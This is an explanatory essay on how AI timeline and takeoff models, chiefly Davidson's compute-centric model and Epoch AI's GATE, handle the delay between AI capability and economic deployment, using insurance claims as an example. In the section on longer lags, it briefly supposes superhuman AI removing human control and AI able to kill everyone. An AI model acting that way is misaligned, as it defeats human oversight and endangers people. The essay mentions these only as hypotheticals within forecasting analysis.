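# How AI timeline and takeoff models represent the delay between capability and economic use

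## What is the lag between AI capability and economic use, and how can a model include it?

AI timeline models are quantitative forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Takeoff models estimate how quickly AI will go from doing a valuable part of the world's mental work to doing nearly all of it. Both shape expectations in research, industry and government, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation.

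Firms take years to put an invention to good use, and both kinds of model have to deal with this delay. A forecast that AI will transform the economy by 2035 combines a prediction about when AI will be capable enough with one about how long organisations will take to adopt it, and the single date doesn't show how much of the wait comes from each. The wait due to organisations is the *deployment lag*, the time between the first AI that can do a task at a profitable cost and its wide use for that task.

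### One task, from the first capable AI to most firms

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, a system that the insurer launched in July 2025 to speed up claims for food spoiled by power cuts after storms in Australia. These claims, usually under 500 Australian dollars, used to wait four days or more while staff dealt with damaged houses. Nemo consists of seven AI agents, programs that carry out steps of a job without a person prompting each one. One checks that the policy covers spoiled food, another looks for a storm that matches the claim, and others look for fraud and work out the payout. An employee then reads the summary and decides whether to pay. The whole process, from filing to this review, takes less than five minutes.

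A language model could probably read a receipt and an insurance policy well before July 2025, but that ability alone is not enough to settle claims. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes a method from the products developers build on it, and the first use of a product from the later stage when people adapt to it. He sees a big gap even between the model and the product.

The product also has to be worth more to an insurer than it costs, counting software, checking and mistakes as well as running the model. In September 2026, the American home insurer Hippo launched an AI claims workflow designed to handle 30 to 35% more claims with the same staff (Beinsure, *Home insurtech Hippo launches AI claims workflow to support 35% more volume*, 2026). If the workflow performs as designed, staff time per claim falls by about a quarter, and Hippo can compare that saving with the workflow's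 full cost. Datos Insights' *AI Implementations in Insurance 2026* found that most insurers have AI in production but fewer than a quarter can measure its returns, so many cannot make this comparison.

Companies then have to rebuild the workflow. Allianz did this for Nemo in under 100 days by limiting it to one narrow type of claim. When it described the launch, it was still exploring the use of AI for travel delays, simple car claims and property damage. BCG, a consultancy with an interest in selling such redesigns, argues that insurers gain little from adding AI to processes designed for people. It counts only 38% of property and casualty insurers as getting value at scale from AI in their core workflows.

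A firm that has done the work needed to adopt AI can use it extensively. In Allianz's German pet insurance, 49.7% of claims were processed fully automatically in 2025, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. The industry as a whole is much further behind. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance authority, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, most of them still in trials. The insurers named privacy and security, regulatory compliance and a shortage of skilled staff as the main obstacles. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), only 84 of the 957 uses the insurers reported involved agents like Nemo's, and the insurers expect wider use in claims and other core work within three to five years.

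These figures allow a rough estimate for this one task. If Nemo paid for itself from its launch, the deployment lag began no later than July 2025. If the insurers' estimate of three to five years is right, the lag will end between early 2029 and early 2031, so it will last at least three and a half to five and a half years. Both dates are uncertain. "Wider use" may fall well short of use by most firms, and small claims for spoiled food are about as easy a case as an insurer could pick.

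More than half of the European insurers in the survey have some generative AI, but AI probably handles only a small share of claims from start to finish. The estimated length of a deployment lag therefore depends on which share one measures and what threshold one sets for "wide" use.

### Capability milestones and impact milestones

A *capability milestone* is the date when AI becomes able to do something, whether or not anyone uses it, such as the first year AI can settle a spoiled-food claim more cheaply than staff can. An *impact milestone* is the date when AI has had a given effect on output, growth or employment, such as the year insurers' cost per claim has halved. The deployment lag makes up much of the time between them.

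Even specialists can easily confuse capability with economic use. In a survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions. Most of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording, because one question asked about tasks and the other about occupations. Sarma and colleagues, who quote the survey, instead say that the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would make the gap look like an enormous deployment lag.

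Capability may also be easier to forecast than social effects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo on what AI would look like by 2026. The guide rates the essay's predictions about the technology as eerily accurate and its predictions about social effects as poor. One essay is thin evidence, but the difference is plausible because social effects depend on the decisions of many people.

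### The terms that takeoff models use

Much of the vocabulary comes from Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). The framework is "compute-centric" because it forecasts AI progress mainly from the computation used in training. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so Davidson multiplies the physical computation by the algorithms' efficiency and calls the product *effective compute*. For example, one operation with 2025 algorithms might be worth ten with 2020 algorithms.

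To say how capable AI is overall, Davidson asks what percentage of cognitive tasks it can do. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that happens in the brain, so it includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the turning of the wrench. Tasks differ greatly in importance, and Davidson weights each by what people earned doing it in 2020:

weight of a task = earnings from time spent on that task / earnings from all tasks

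If workers across all jobs earned 0.5% of the world's pay for processing claims, AI that masters this task adds half a percentage point to the share of cognitive tasks AI can do. *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. The *effective FLOP gap* is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI for 100% of cognitive tasks than for 20% (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). In Davidson's sense, AI can *readily automate* a task if it could take the task over profitably within one year, should organisations make that a priority, and if there is enough computing power to replace the people doing it.

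*Transformative impact* means economic change comparable to the industrial revolution. Forecasters often use world output growth of 30% a year, about ten times the current rate, as the threshold. At that rate the world economy would double in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

*Takeoff speed* then has two meanings, which Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* keeps apart. Capability takeoff is the time from AI with large economic potential, usually AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, to AI that could do them all. Impact takeoff is the time between matching levels of actual impact. A little arithmetic connects them:

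impact takeoff = capability takeoff + (deployment lag at the end − deployment lag at the start)

Suppose AI could do 20% of tasks in 2030 and 100% in 2035, a capability takeoff of five years. If firms need six years to use the earlier AI but only three to use the later one, perhaps because it installs itself, the impacts arrive in 2036 and 2038, and the impact takeoff lasts two years. If regulators and wary customers stretch the later lag to ten years, the impacts arrive in 2036 and 2045, and the impact takeoff lasts nine years. Even a long deployment lag therefore makes the impact takeoff more gradual than the capability takeoff only if the lag grows as AI improves.

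The last idea is *feedback*, in which AI already in use speeds up AI progress. AI can do research on better algorithms, help design and produce chips, or raise output and so leave more money for the next training run. Because of feedback, the effect of a lag depends on where in the economy it occurs. Slow adoption by insurers keeps insurance expensive for longer, while slow adoption by AI laboratories or chip makers also delays the next generation of AI. A model's assumptions about deployment in those industries therefore affect its predicted dates for capability milestones.

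### Six ways to handle the lag

A modeller must still choose how to represent the lag. The table uses the example of AI that can settle claims profitably from 2025.

| Treatment | What happens to the claims | Type of model that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the lag | All insurers use the AI in 2025 | The simulations inside compute-centric takeoff models |
| Build it into the milestone's definition | The AI counts as capable only once insurers could install it within a set time | The milestones of compute-centric takeoff models |
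| Add a fixed delay | With a delay of five years, all insurers switch in 2030 | Some growth models |
| Impose an adoption curve | A few insurers switch early, most near the midpoint, some very late | Economists' models of AI's effect on output and jobs |
| Make investment costly to speed up | Insurers would switch at once, but the chips to serve them all arrive gradually | Integrated economic models, which simulate AI investment and the rest of the economy together |
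| Adjust the result by judgment | The model's answer is 2025, and the forecaster moves it by hand | Compute-centric forecasts, and scenario forecasts, whose authors date each step of a story |

These treatments can be combined, and Davidson uses three in a single piece of work: the simulation has no lag between developing AI and deploying it, the milestone definitions allow a year for deployment, and Davidson adjusted the final results by eye for this and other omissions. Readers can see that such an adjustment was made, but nobody else can rerun it with different numbers. A lag inside a definition is much easier to miss. The date when "AI could readily automate 20% of tasks" would come earlier if the definition gave organisations five years instead of one, although the wording seems to describe only the AI.

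The fixed delay is the simplest to program. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) mentions time delays as a way to make output lag behind the technology within a single economy. Davidson's simulation includes such a delay between hardware research and the production of new chips.

Unlike the other ways to model the lag, costly investment slows growth in the amount of AI in the economy. An *adjustment cost* is the extra cost of expanding a stock of capital or chips quickly. A firm that wants ten times as many chips pays more per chip if it buys them all by next year than if it spreads the order over five years. It therefore spreads the order, and output climbs slowly even if every chip is in use from the day it arrives. Adjustment costs cannot represent the delay at an insurer that has bought all the software it needs but has not yet changed its procedures.

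### The adoption curve and the fixed delay

An *adoption curve* is a function that gives the share of possible users or tasks that have taken up a technology by each date. It is usually S-shaped. Economists and sociologists have fitted such curves to new products since the 1950s and 1960s, and *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) lists five mathematical versions. The most common is the logistic curve:

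share = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t50)))

Here t is the date, t50 is the date at which half of the potential users have adopted, and k sets the steepness. The share grows at a rate of k × share × (1 − share) per year. Growth is slow at the start because potential users have few adopters to learn from, and slow at the end because few people are left to adopt.

The time the share takes to rise from 10% to 90% determines k. The exponential term equals 9 when the share is 10% and 1/9 when it is 90%, so k multiplied by the time between those points equals 2 × ln 9, or about 4.39. The rise therefore takes 4.39/k years. If it takes ten years, k is about 0.44, and the share grows by about 11 percentage points a year at its fastest.

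Ten years is a reasonable lag to use as an example. Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs estimated a lag of 8 to 12 years based on the spread of computing. If that range is the time adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90%, the logistic growth rate k is between 0.37 and 0.55. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, a stress test of what rapid automation could do to spending and credit, uses a much higher k of 2.0, which shortens the same rise to 2.2 years.

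A fixed delay of D years instead replaces t with t − D everywhere, which moves the whole path to the right without changing its slope. The next table shows a single task that AI can do profitably from year 0, with a midpoint or delay of ten years in every column.

| Years since AI could do the task profitably | Logistic, k = 0.44 | Logistic, k = 2.0 | Fixed delay of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | under 0.1% | 0% |
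| 8 | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 12 | 71% | 98% | 100% |
| 15 | 90% | over 99.9% | 100% |

As k rises, the logistic curve approaches the fixed delay, which amounts to assuming that every firm in the world adopts the new capability on the same day.

The difference also affects takeoff speed. In the earlier example, the share of tasks AI can do rises evenly from 20% in 2030 to 100% in 2035, so capability goes from 20% to 90% in about four and a half years. With a fixed delay of ten years, actual use covers the same range in the same time, starting in 2040. If each task follows its own logistic curve, with k at 0.44 and a midpoint ten years after AI masters it, use reaches 20% in mid-2038 and 90% in mid-2047. The impact takeoff then lasts about nine years, because the early effects come sooner than under the fixed delay and the late ones come later.

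A modeller can also apply one adoption curve to the whole economy, as Chen does, and multiply the adoption share by the share of tasks that AI can do. This is convenient, but once the curve has flattened near its top, any task that AI newly masters goes almost straight into use. For example, firms that had already automated their claims departments would need almost no time to automate their legal ones. Firms might well be faster the second time, but here the speed is only a by-product of multiplying the two shares.

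The S-shaped curve is also a modeling choice. For countries that import their AI, *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* uses an equation in which a country closes its gap to the frontier at a speed proportional to the remaining gap. If that proportion stays constant, progress is fastest in the first year and slows from there, without the long, slow start of a logistic curve.

### Lags end, bottlenecks stay

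Nemo's agents take less than five minutes to bring a claim to its final review, but customers wait between several hours and a day for the claim to go through. Most of the wait must therefore come from other steps, and making the agents a hundred times faster would hardly shorten it. This is a *task bottleneck*, the limit that tasks still done slowly place on total output, however cheap the automated tasks become.

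A deployment lag ends with time, even if AI never improves again, as insurers replace old systems, regulators issue guidance, and AI use gradually spreads. But time alone doesn't remove a bottleneck, which lasts until someone finds a faster way to do the slow but necessary task, or a way to do without it.

Slow adoption and limited capability can look identical in economic statistics. Suppose claims settled per employee have risen by 10% across the insurance industry. One possible explanation is that AI can take over three-quarters of the work, which lets each employee settle four times as many claims, but only offices with about 3% of the industry's staff have installed it. Productivity would then be on its way to quadrupling as the other offices install it. Another is that every office has installed AI but it can take over only 9% of the work, in which case the rise is already over.

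Unlike growth figures alone, counts of actual use such as EIOPA's can distinguish these cases, as long as they record how much of the work AI does and not just whether a firm has it. Fortune links the present weak aggregates to the productivity J-curve, the idea that firms adopting a major technology first spend heavily on reorganising themselves, so measured productivity dips or stalls before it climbs. If that is right, growth figures can look worst while deployment is going well.

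Chen's model contains both a lag and permanent limits on automation. The steepness parameter k represents the lag, which fades within a few years. Chen also assumes that AI will in the long run be able to do only 40 to 80% of tasks, and that firms will never automate more than 80% of those. At the midpoint of the 40 to 80% range, AI never does more than 48% of all tasks (0.60 × 0.80). The 80% ceiling is permanent, even though it appears with k in the adoption curve and Chen justifies it by the costs of integration and checking, which usually explain delays. People keep the remaining tasks, about half of the total, and these can hold back total output for as long as they remain slow.

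## How does the compute-centric takeoff model treat the time needed to deploy AI?

Davidson built his takeoff model on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" forecast, usually known as Bio Anchors. Cotra used comparisons with brains and other biological systems to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. She then projected how fast the largest training runs would grow. Her forecast date is the year when the largest run first meets the requirement.

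According to the recap in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the size of a training run in Bio Anchors is the product of three numbers:

effective compute in a training run = dollars spent on computation × operations per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms compared with 2020

In Cotra's best guess, each of these doubles every two to three years at first, so the largest run grows tenfold in a little under three years. None of the three describes firms using AI. Transformative AI is defined by its economic effect, as AI that raises economic growth about tenfold, but the forecast date is the year when somebody could train such a system. Reading it as the year when growth rises tenfold assumes that deployment takes no time.

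### How the Full Takeoff Model works

Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model keeps Cotra's method and adds the effects of earlier, weaker AI, which can already do part of the world's work, including part of the work of improving AI. The simulation repeats the same loop in each short time step.

The loop starts with the effective compute in the largest training run, which sets the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. Davidson's best guess is that training AI that can do 20% of tasks takes 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms, and training AI that can do all of them takes 10^36. This difference, the effective FLOP gap, is a factor of 10,000. Each further tenfold increase in effective training compute adds more tasks than the one before.

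The share of tasks goes into three production functions, formulas that turn inputs into output. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, one covers goods and services, one hardware research and one software research. Each combines capital, human labour and the effective compute available to run AI. The *Takeoff speeds report* has a simplified version for goods and services:

Y = K^0.5 × L^(0.5 × (1 − f)) × C^(0.5 × f)

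Here Y is world output, K is capital, L is human labour, C is the effective compute used to run AI, and f is the share of cognitive tasks that AI performs. As f rises, output depends less on the number of workers and more on compute, which grows much faster.

AI adds 0.5 × f × (growth rate of C) to the growth of output, where f is the share of tasks AI performs and C is compute. If compute grows at 100% a year and AI performs 60% of tasks, AI adds 30 percentage points to annual output growth, which is the usual threshold for transformative impact. The simulation uses a stricter formula in which the tasks people still perform limit total output, so AI must perform a larger share of tasks to produce the same growth.

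In the last step, economic growth and research feed back into AI development. A richer world spends more on chips, hardware research increases the number of operations each dollar buys, and software research makes each operation more productive. The next training run is larger, AI can do more tasks, and output and research grow even faster.

### The simulation has no lag

A deployment lag would enter these formulas through f. In the simulation, the share of tasks that AI performs always equals the share it could readily automate. If AI could readily automate 60% of tasks but firms used it for only 10%, then under the simplified formula AI would add 5 percentage points to annual growth instead of 30.

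A footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* gives reasons firms might not use AI that is good enough and cheap enough for a task. Regulations can hinder its use, people whose position depends on the old method can resist, and fitting the AI into a workflow takes some effort even in easy cases. The simulation includes none of these delays.

The model also has no delay in moving people to new work. In Davidson's example, AI takes over half of all tasks. People then concentrate on the other half, which doubles the labour on each remaining task and doubles output. Very large amounts of AI labour on the automated half could raise output by a further factor of up to four, for a total of up to eight. The initial doubling requires every displaced worker to find and learn a new task immediately. Davidson thinks the missing delay matters most if AI takes over whole jobs, and less if it takes over parts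 of jobs and the same people do the rest.

Davidson's starting point for the model probably also assumes something about lags. He put the size of the AI market at $10 billion to $100 billion a year, and inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, since 1% would be worth about $500 billion. But low sales can also mean that firms have been slow to buy useful AI, in which case the AI of the time may have been able to readily automate more than 1% of tasks.

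The inference affects the results because Davidson redrew most parameter values in any simulation that started with AI above 1% of the economy's tasks or 5% of research tasks. This lowered the median effective FLOP gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3, which shortens takeoff. If the deployment lag were long, some of the wider gaps he excluded would have been consistent with the sales figures.

### Up to a year in the word "readily"

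The simulation has no deployment lag, but its milestones are defined to allow for one. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations could fit it into their work within a year. For AI to readily automate the task, as Davidson defines it, there must also be enough computing power to replace the people doing it. If people write a billion emails a day, for example, AI has to be able to write more than a billion a day. This extra condition usually changes the results by less than a year, according to notes in the copy of the report on the website of Open Philanthropy, the funder that published it.

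The one-year limit applies to what Davidson calls the necessary deployment lag, the time organisations would need if they tried hard. The actual lag can be much longer. Allianz rebuilt its process for spoiled-food claims in under 100 days. If another insurer could do the same but waits six years, the AI still counts as able to readily perform the task from the start of those six years.

If the work would take even a determined insurer three years, the AI does not meet the milestone. Meeting it requires better AI that needs less reorganisation, perhaps because it can read the insurer's old files as they are. So under this definition, slow reorganisation raises the training requirement.

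This requirement probably rises more for weak AI than for strong AI, because automating part of a job is often awkward. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of AI that can write a presentation, but only from a plan in a particular format. Preparing that plan may take a person more time than the AI saves. AI that can do the whole job, from research to delivery, doesn't need someone to prepare a plan for it.

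A toy model in the same report shows how strong the effect could be. It has 100 small tasks and many jobs that each require 90 of them. AI masters the tasks one at a time in random order, but it is not useful in a job until it can do 80 of that job's 90 tasks. For a typical job, this happens when AI has mastered about 89 of the 100 tasks. By the time it has mastered nearly all 100, it can do whole jobs. Useful partial automation therefore begins only shortly before full automation.

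Davidson uses this argument to choose a smaller effective FLOP gap than he otherwise would. Holding the necessary lag at one year moves the 20% milestone closer to the 100% milestone, which shortens takeoff. It also delays AGI if the training requirement for AGI stays the same, because AI useful enough to speed up research arrives later.

Assuming a fixed year for deployment leaves out one way in which deployment makes further deployment easier. Once a firm has automated some tasks, its records and procedures are more standardised, so weaker AI may be enough to automate related tasks. Davidson suggests that a better model would lower the training requirement for 30% of tasks once AI had been able to do 20% for a few years. He expects this change would make both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely, but thinks the effect is small compared with the uncertainty about the training requirements.

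### Delays in investment and chip production

In the model, investment starts to grow faster at "wake-up", Davidson's term for when companies and governments recognise what AI could be worth. His best guess is that this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, although a note in Open Philanthropy's copy gives 3%. At $500 billion per percentage point, 6% is worth about $3 trillion a year.

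After wake-up, the labour and capital in hardware research grow at about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the number of software researchers grows at 25% instead of 20%. World spending on chips doubles about every three years. The share of the world's chips used for the largest training run also rises quickly until it reaches a cap.

Davidson gives two explanations for the extra money: AI companies could reinvest their revenue, or impressive demonstrations could attract investors. He models neither in detail. There is little need to choose between them if there is no deployment lag, because AI that could readily automate 6% of tasks is already doing so and earning money. With a lag, the choice matters a great deal, because demonstrations could make investment take off even without customers, while most firms were still running trials. If investors waited for revenue, slow adoption by ordinary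 firms would delay wake-up and therefore AGI.

The model also represents delays in getting better chips. Developers can install improved software on every existing chip at once, but manufacturers have to produce chips with a new design, and sometimes build a factory first. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the time to build a chip factory at two to five years. The simulation therefore tracks the world's stock of chips and adds each year's production to it. An optional setting adds a fixed delay between designing a chip and starting to produce it.

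Hardware research also has a delayed effect, because progress depends on all the money spent so far. In Davidson's calculation, if annual research spending starts growing at 17% instead of 5%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10%. These delays slow the arrival of better AI, but firms in the simulation use AI as soon as it exists.

### What the model predicted in 2023

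Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with parameter values drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible. The median year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors. One simulation in ten reached this milestone before 2030, and at least one in ten did not reach it this century. Among the simulations that reached it by 2100, the median time from 20% to 100% of tasks was 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

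The medians depend heavily on how hard AGI is to train. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from about 10^36 operations to 10^31, the median date moved to late 2033 and the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. A development version of the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives medians of 2045 and 3.6 years, slightly different from those in the published report.

The lack of a deployment lag is easiest to see in the model's figures for world output. The first two columns are Davidson's medians, and the third converts each doubling time into a yearly growth rate.

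| Years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | about 170% |

In the model, world output growth passes 30% a year about two years before AI can do every cognitive task, because AI that can do most tasks is enough for very fast growth and firms put it to use immediately. A three-year deployment lag would reverse this order, even if it did not affect AI progress. Davidson says the lack of such lags strongly suggests that these growth rates are too high.

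The same problem affects AI researcher Paul Christiano's test of takeoff speed, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives slow takeoff a 74% probability with the higher training requirement and 49% with the lower one. Slow, uneven adoption would spread the growth out and raise both probabilities. If lags suddenly disappeared when AI became very capable, both would fall, because years of postponed growth would arrive together. Davidson trusts the model's capability forecasts more than its impact forecasts, partly because regulation and the work of integrating AI could differ widely between industries.

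### What longer lags would change

Davidson expects deployment lags to delay AGI because AI would help less with AI development. For the same reason, he expects capability takeoff, the period in which AI goes from being able to perform 20% of tasks to 100%, to last longer.

Impact takeoff could still become shorter if firms adopt strong AI much faster than weak AI. The one-year rule in the definition accounts for part of this, since it already requires weak AI to be fairly easy to install, but it doesn't account for a fall in the actual lag, for example from six years to one.

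On balance, Davidson expects impact takeoff to be slower than capability takeoff, because caution and other obstacles delay deployment. He makes an exception for AI well above human intelligence, which might speed up its own deployment or remove human control. In that case, most of AI's impact could come suddenly.

Deployment lags matter most when comparing what weak AI has done with what strong AI could do. Davidson considers the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output and AI being able to kill everyone if it wanted to. He estimates that AI able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about that much. If such AI exists in 2035 but firms take five years to deploy it, the $10 trillion shows up in 2040, two years after the dangerous AI if that exists in 2038. Davidson thinks a negative interval like this is plausible, in which case economic statistics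 would not give warning in time.

### Can a smaller gap stand in for a lag?

David Schneider-Joseph, who reviewed the report for Davidson, doubts that a smaller effective FLOP gap can always represent a deployment lag. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, he agrees that both shorten the time between the milestones, but argues that the path from one milestone to the next may be completely different, especially if AI research speeds itself up.

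Davidson gives about a 65% chance to a "software-only singularity", in which AGIs improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whether this happens depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so the doublings get shorter if r is above 1.

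The *Takeoff speeds report* tentatively puts r at about 2 after accounting for the computing power that experiments need. At that value, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, as Davidson thinks possible, and r stays at 2, ten doublings take about 3.3 months and make the software about a thousand times more efficient.

If laboratories had to wait three months before using each improvement in their own research, the first improved AIs, ready after one month, would start work in month four. Without the delay, all ten doublings would have been over by then. Progress could still become very fast, but the AIs doing the research would always be at least three months out of date. A smaller effective FLOP gap would not have this effect, because it changes only the starting point and not the acceleration.

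Schneider-Joseph finds it plausible that deployment lags shrink towards zero as AGI approaches, but he asks Davidson either to argue for this assumption openly or to include the lags in the simulation. The objection seems arithmetically right to me, and it also applies to the definition of "readily".

A year spent changing workflows matters little in a twelve-year takeoff, but it is longer than the entire takeoff in the fastest 10% of the simulations.

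### The 30% correction

Davidson's adjustment, made by eye, generally lengthens takeoff by about 30%. It covers delays in deploying AI within AI research, delays in moving people to new work, and chores such as gathering training data. He doesn't say how much each contributes. Thirty per cent of the median 2.9-year takeoff is about ten months, so deployment delays must add less than that.

He also adjusted his estimates in the other direction, adding about 10 percentage points to the probability that takeoff lasts less than a year, mostly because AI capabilities might jump suddenly. The table compares the simulated takeoff lengths with his final estimates.

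| Percentile | Simulation, years | Davidson's final estimate, years |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

The median hardly changes because the two adjustments nearly cancel at that point. The 30% increase is clearest at the 80th percentile, which rises from 7.6 to 10 years. Comparing only the medians would therefore suggest that lags make almost no difference.

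The correction accounts for ordinary testing and gradual release, but not for unusually large efforts to slow down, such as holding back deployment for more than six months for fear of catastrophe. It applies only to the time between two capability milestones, so it can't be used to estimate how late AI would reach insurers or hospitals. Davidson's summary has no similar correction for the 2043 date or the growth rates of world output.

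### Why Davidson expects short lags where they matter most

Davidson expects much shorter lags in AI research and chip production than in customer-facing industries, because neither deals directly with the public. They therefore face fewer regulations and less resistance from customers who distrust AI. If AI laboratories took a decade to adopt their own inventions, a 30% correction would be far too small.

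In the model, the rest of the economy affects AI progress mainly through money. If automation raises world growth from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest training run grows 4 percentage points faster. That increase is modest compared with the growth in world chip spending, which Davidson assumes is about 22% a year after wake-up. Slow adoption by insurers would therefore delay AGI only slightly at first, though it would matter more once AI could double world output within a few years.

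In research, AI's direct contribution becomes important earlier. The simplified formulas in the *Takeoff speeds report* imply that once AI performs about 25% of the tasks in software and hardware research, it adds more to the growth of that research than extra people and money do. For spending on chips, the threshold is about 45%. Bottlenecks would raise both thresholds. A delay in deploying AI in research would therefore matter most after AI had become capable of a quarter or more of the work.

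Davidson's argument is more convincing for software than for chips. A laboratory can try a new AI system on its own code the day training ends, but a chip maker still has to manufacture the chips that AI helped design. Davidson acknowledges that deployment lags might be long enough for AGI to arrive before earlier AI has improved hardware much.

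## How does the GATE model slow AI's economic effects without an adoption delay?

The GATE model, which the research organisation Epoch AI released in March 2025, calculates the best amount to invest in AI each year, whereas Davidson set by hand how fast investment would grow after wake-up. GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, where "endogenous" means that the model determines investment itself. It is an integrated assessment model, a type common in climate economics, which simulates a technology together with the economy that funds it.

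Firms in GATE need no time to adopt AI. The economic effects still build up over several years, mainly because expanding the supply of chips quickly is very expensive and because tasks that AI cannot yet do limit output.

### Three modules and a planner

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) has three modules. The AI development module turns spending on chips, and on research into better chips and software, into effective compute. As in Davidson's model, better software helps immediately, while better chip designs apply only to new chips.

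The automation module turns effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do. This share is 10% when the simulation starts in 2025, and the largest training run at that point uses 5 × 10^25 operations. The share stays at 10% until effective training compute reaches roughly 10^30.5 operations, then rises by about 15 percentage points with every tenfold increase, reaching 100% at 10^36.5. Using more compute to run the AI can make up for some of the missing training.

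GATE's percentages cover physical as well as mental work, unlike Davidson's. Epoch AI acknowledges in *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, that AI would in practice need equipment such as robots. In the simulation, however, enough chips can replace a plumber without any such equipment.

In the macroeconomic module, AI and human labour combine with ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, to produce world output. Part of this output pays for more chips and research, which restarts the loop.

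A single imaginary planner makes all the decisions. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides computing power between training AI and running it. The aim is to make the following sum over all future years as large as possible:

exp(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person, t is time in years, β is a discount rate of 5% a year and g is population growth of 0.25% a year. The last parameter, η, is 1.45 and sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Once people consume ten times as much, an extra dollar is worth about 1/28 of what it was before. The planner therefore has less reason to cut most of today's consumption so that much richer people can consume even more later, which already limits investment in AI.

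By default, GATE's planner knows from the start how much compute each task requires and that AI will eventually be able to do every task. The planner never has to wait for AI to earn money before investing, whereas Davidson left open whether investors would wait.

### AI starts work as soon as there are chips to run it

With the default exponents, the production function is:

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

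Y is world output, A is a fixed level of productivity, K is ordinary capital, and T is the labour on all tasks combined. The labour on a single task i is:

T_i = L_i + N_i if AI can do the task, and L_i if it cannot

L_i is the number of people working on the task, and N_i is the number of AI workers. One AI worker is the computing power needed to match one person, so N_i is the computing power the planner assigns to the task divided by that amount.

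Suppose it takes 10^20 operations a year to match one insurance claims handler. If the planner assigns 10^26 operations a year to claims, a million fully productive AI claims handlers join the human ones that same year. No insurer has to run a trial, connect the AI to its records or change its procedures. The only limits are the supply of chips and whether AI can do the task.

GATE has neither a fixed delay nor an adoption curve of the kind that some economists' models impose. A fixed delay would be easy to add to this formula by changing the condition "AI can do the task" to "AI could do the task D years ago", with D set to five, for example.

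Running costs come closest to producing gradual uptake. Matching a person takes at least 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest. At the model's 2025 chip prices, that requires about a tenth of a cent's worth of hardware and $1 million's worth, respectively. AI can also do tasks somewhat beyond its training by computing for longer, at up to 100,000 times the minimum running cost. The planner may therefore leave most of a newly mastered task to people and shift it to AI as computing gets cheaper. This wait occurs because AI is still too expensive for the task, so any deployment lag would come after it.

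"Full automation" in GATE is accordingly a capability milestone, as Potlogea and Ho explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025).

The starting share of 10% is based partly on past spending on computing. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, under their production function, the roughly 0.1% of world output spent on computing by the 2000s implies that computers performed about 10% of tasks. Slow adoption would also keep spending low, so this inference has the same weakness as Davidson's from AI sales.

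### Paying more to expand faster

The clearest brake in GATE is the adjustment cost. For ordinary capital, the formula is:

I_K = I_k + a_K × I_k² / (2K)

I_K is the money spent in a year, I_k is the capital it adds, K is the existing stock, and a_K is a timescale in years. The second term is the adjustment cost. Adding capital twice as fast quadruples this cost.

If a_K is at its default of one year and the planner spends as much as the entire existing capital stock is worth, then 1 = x + x²/2, where x is the capital added as a share of the stock. This gives x = √3 − 1, or about 0.73, so 73% of the money becomes capital and 27% is lost to adjustment costs. Erdil and colleagues put the loss in this example at around 70% in the paper's parameter table, and Epoch AI repeats that figure in the model's online documentation, but it does not follow from the formula. Someone may have mistaken the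 share that becomes capital for the share lost.

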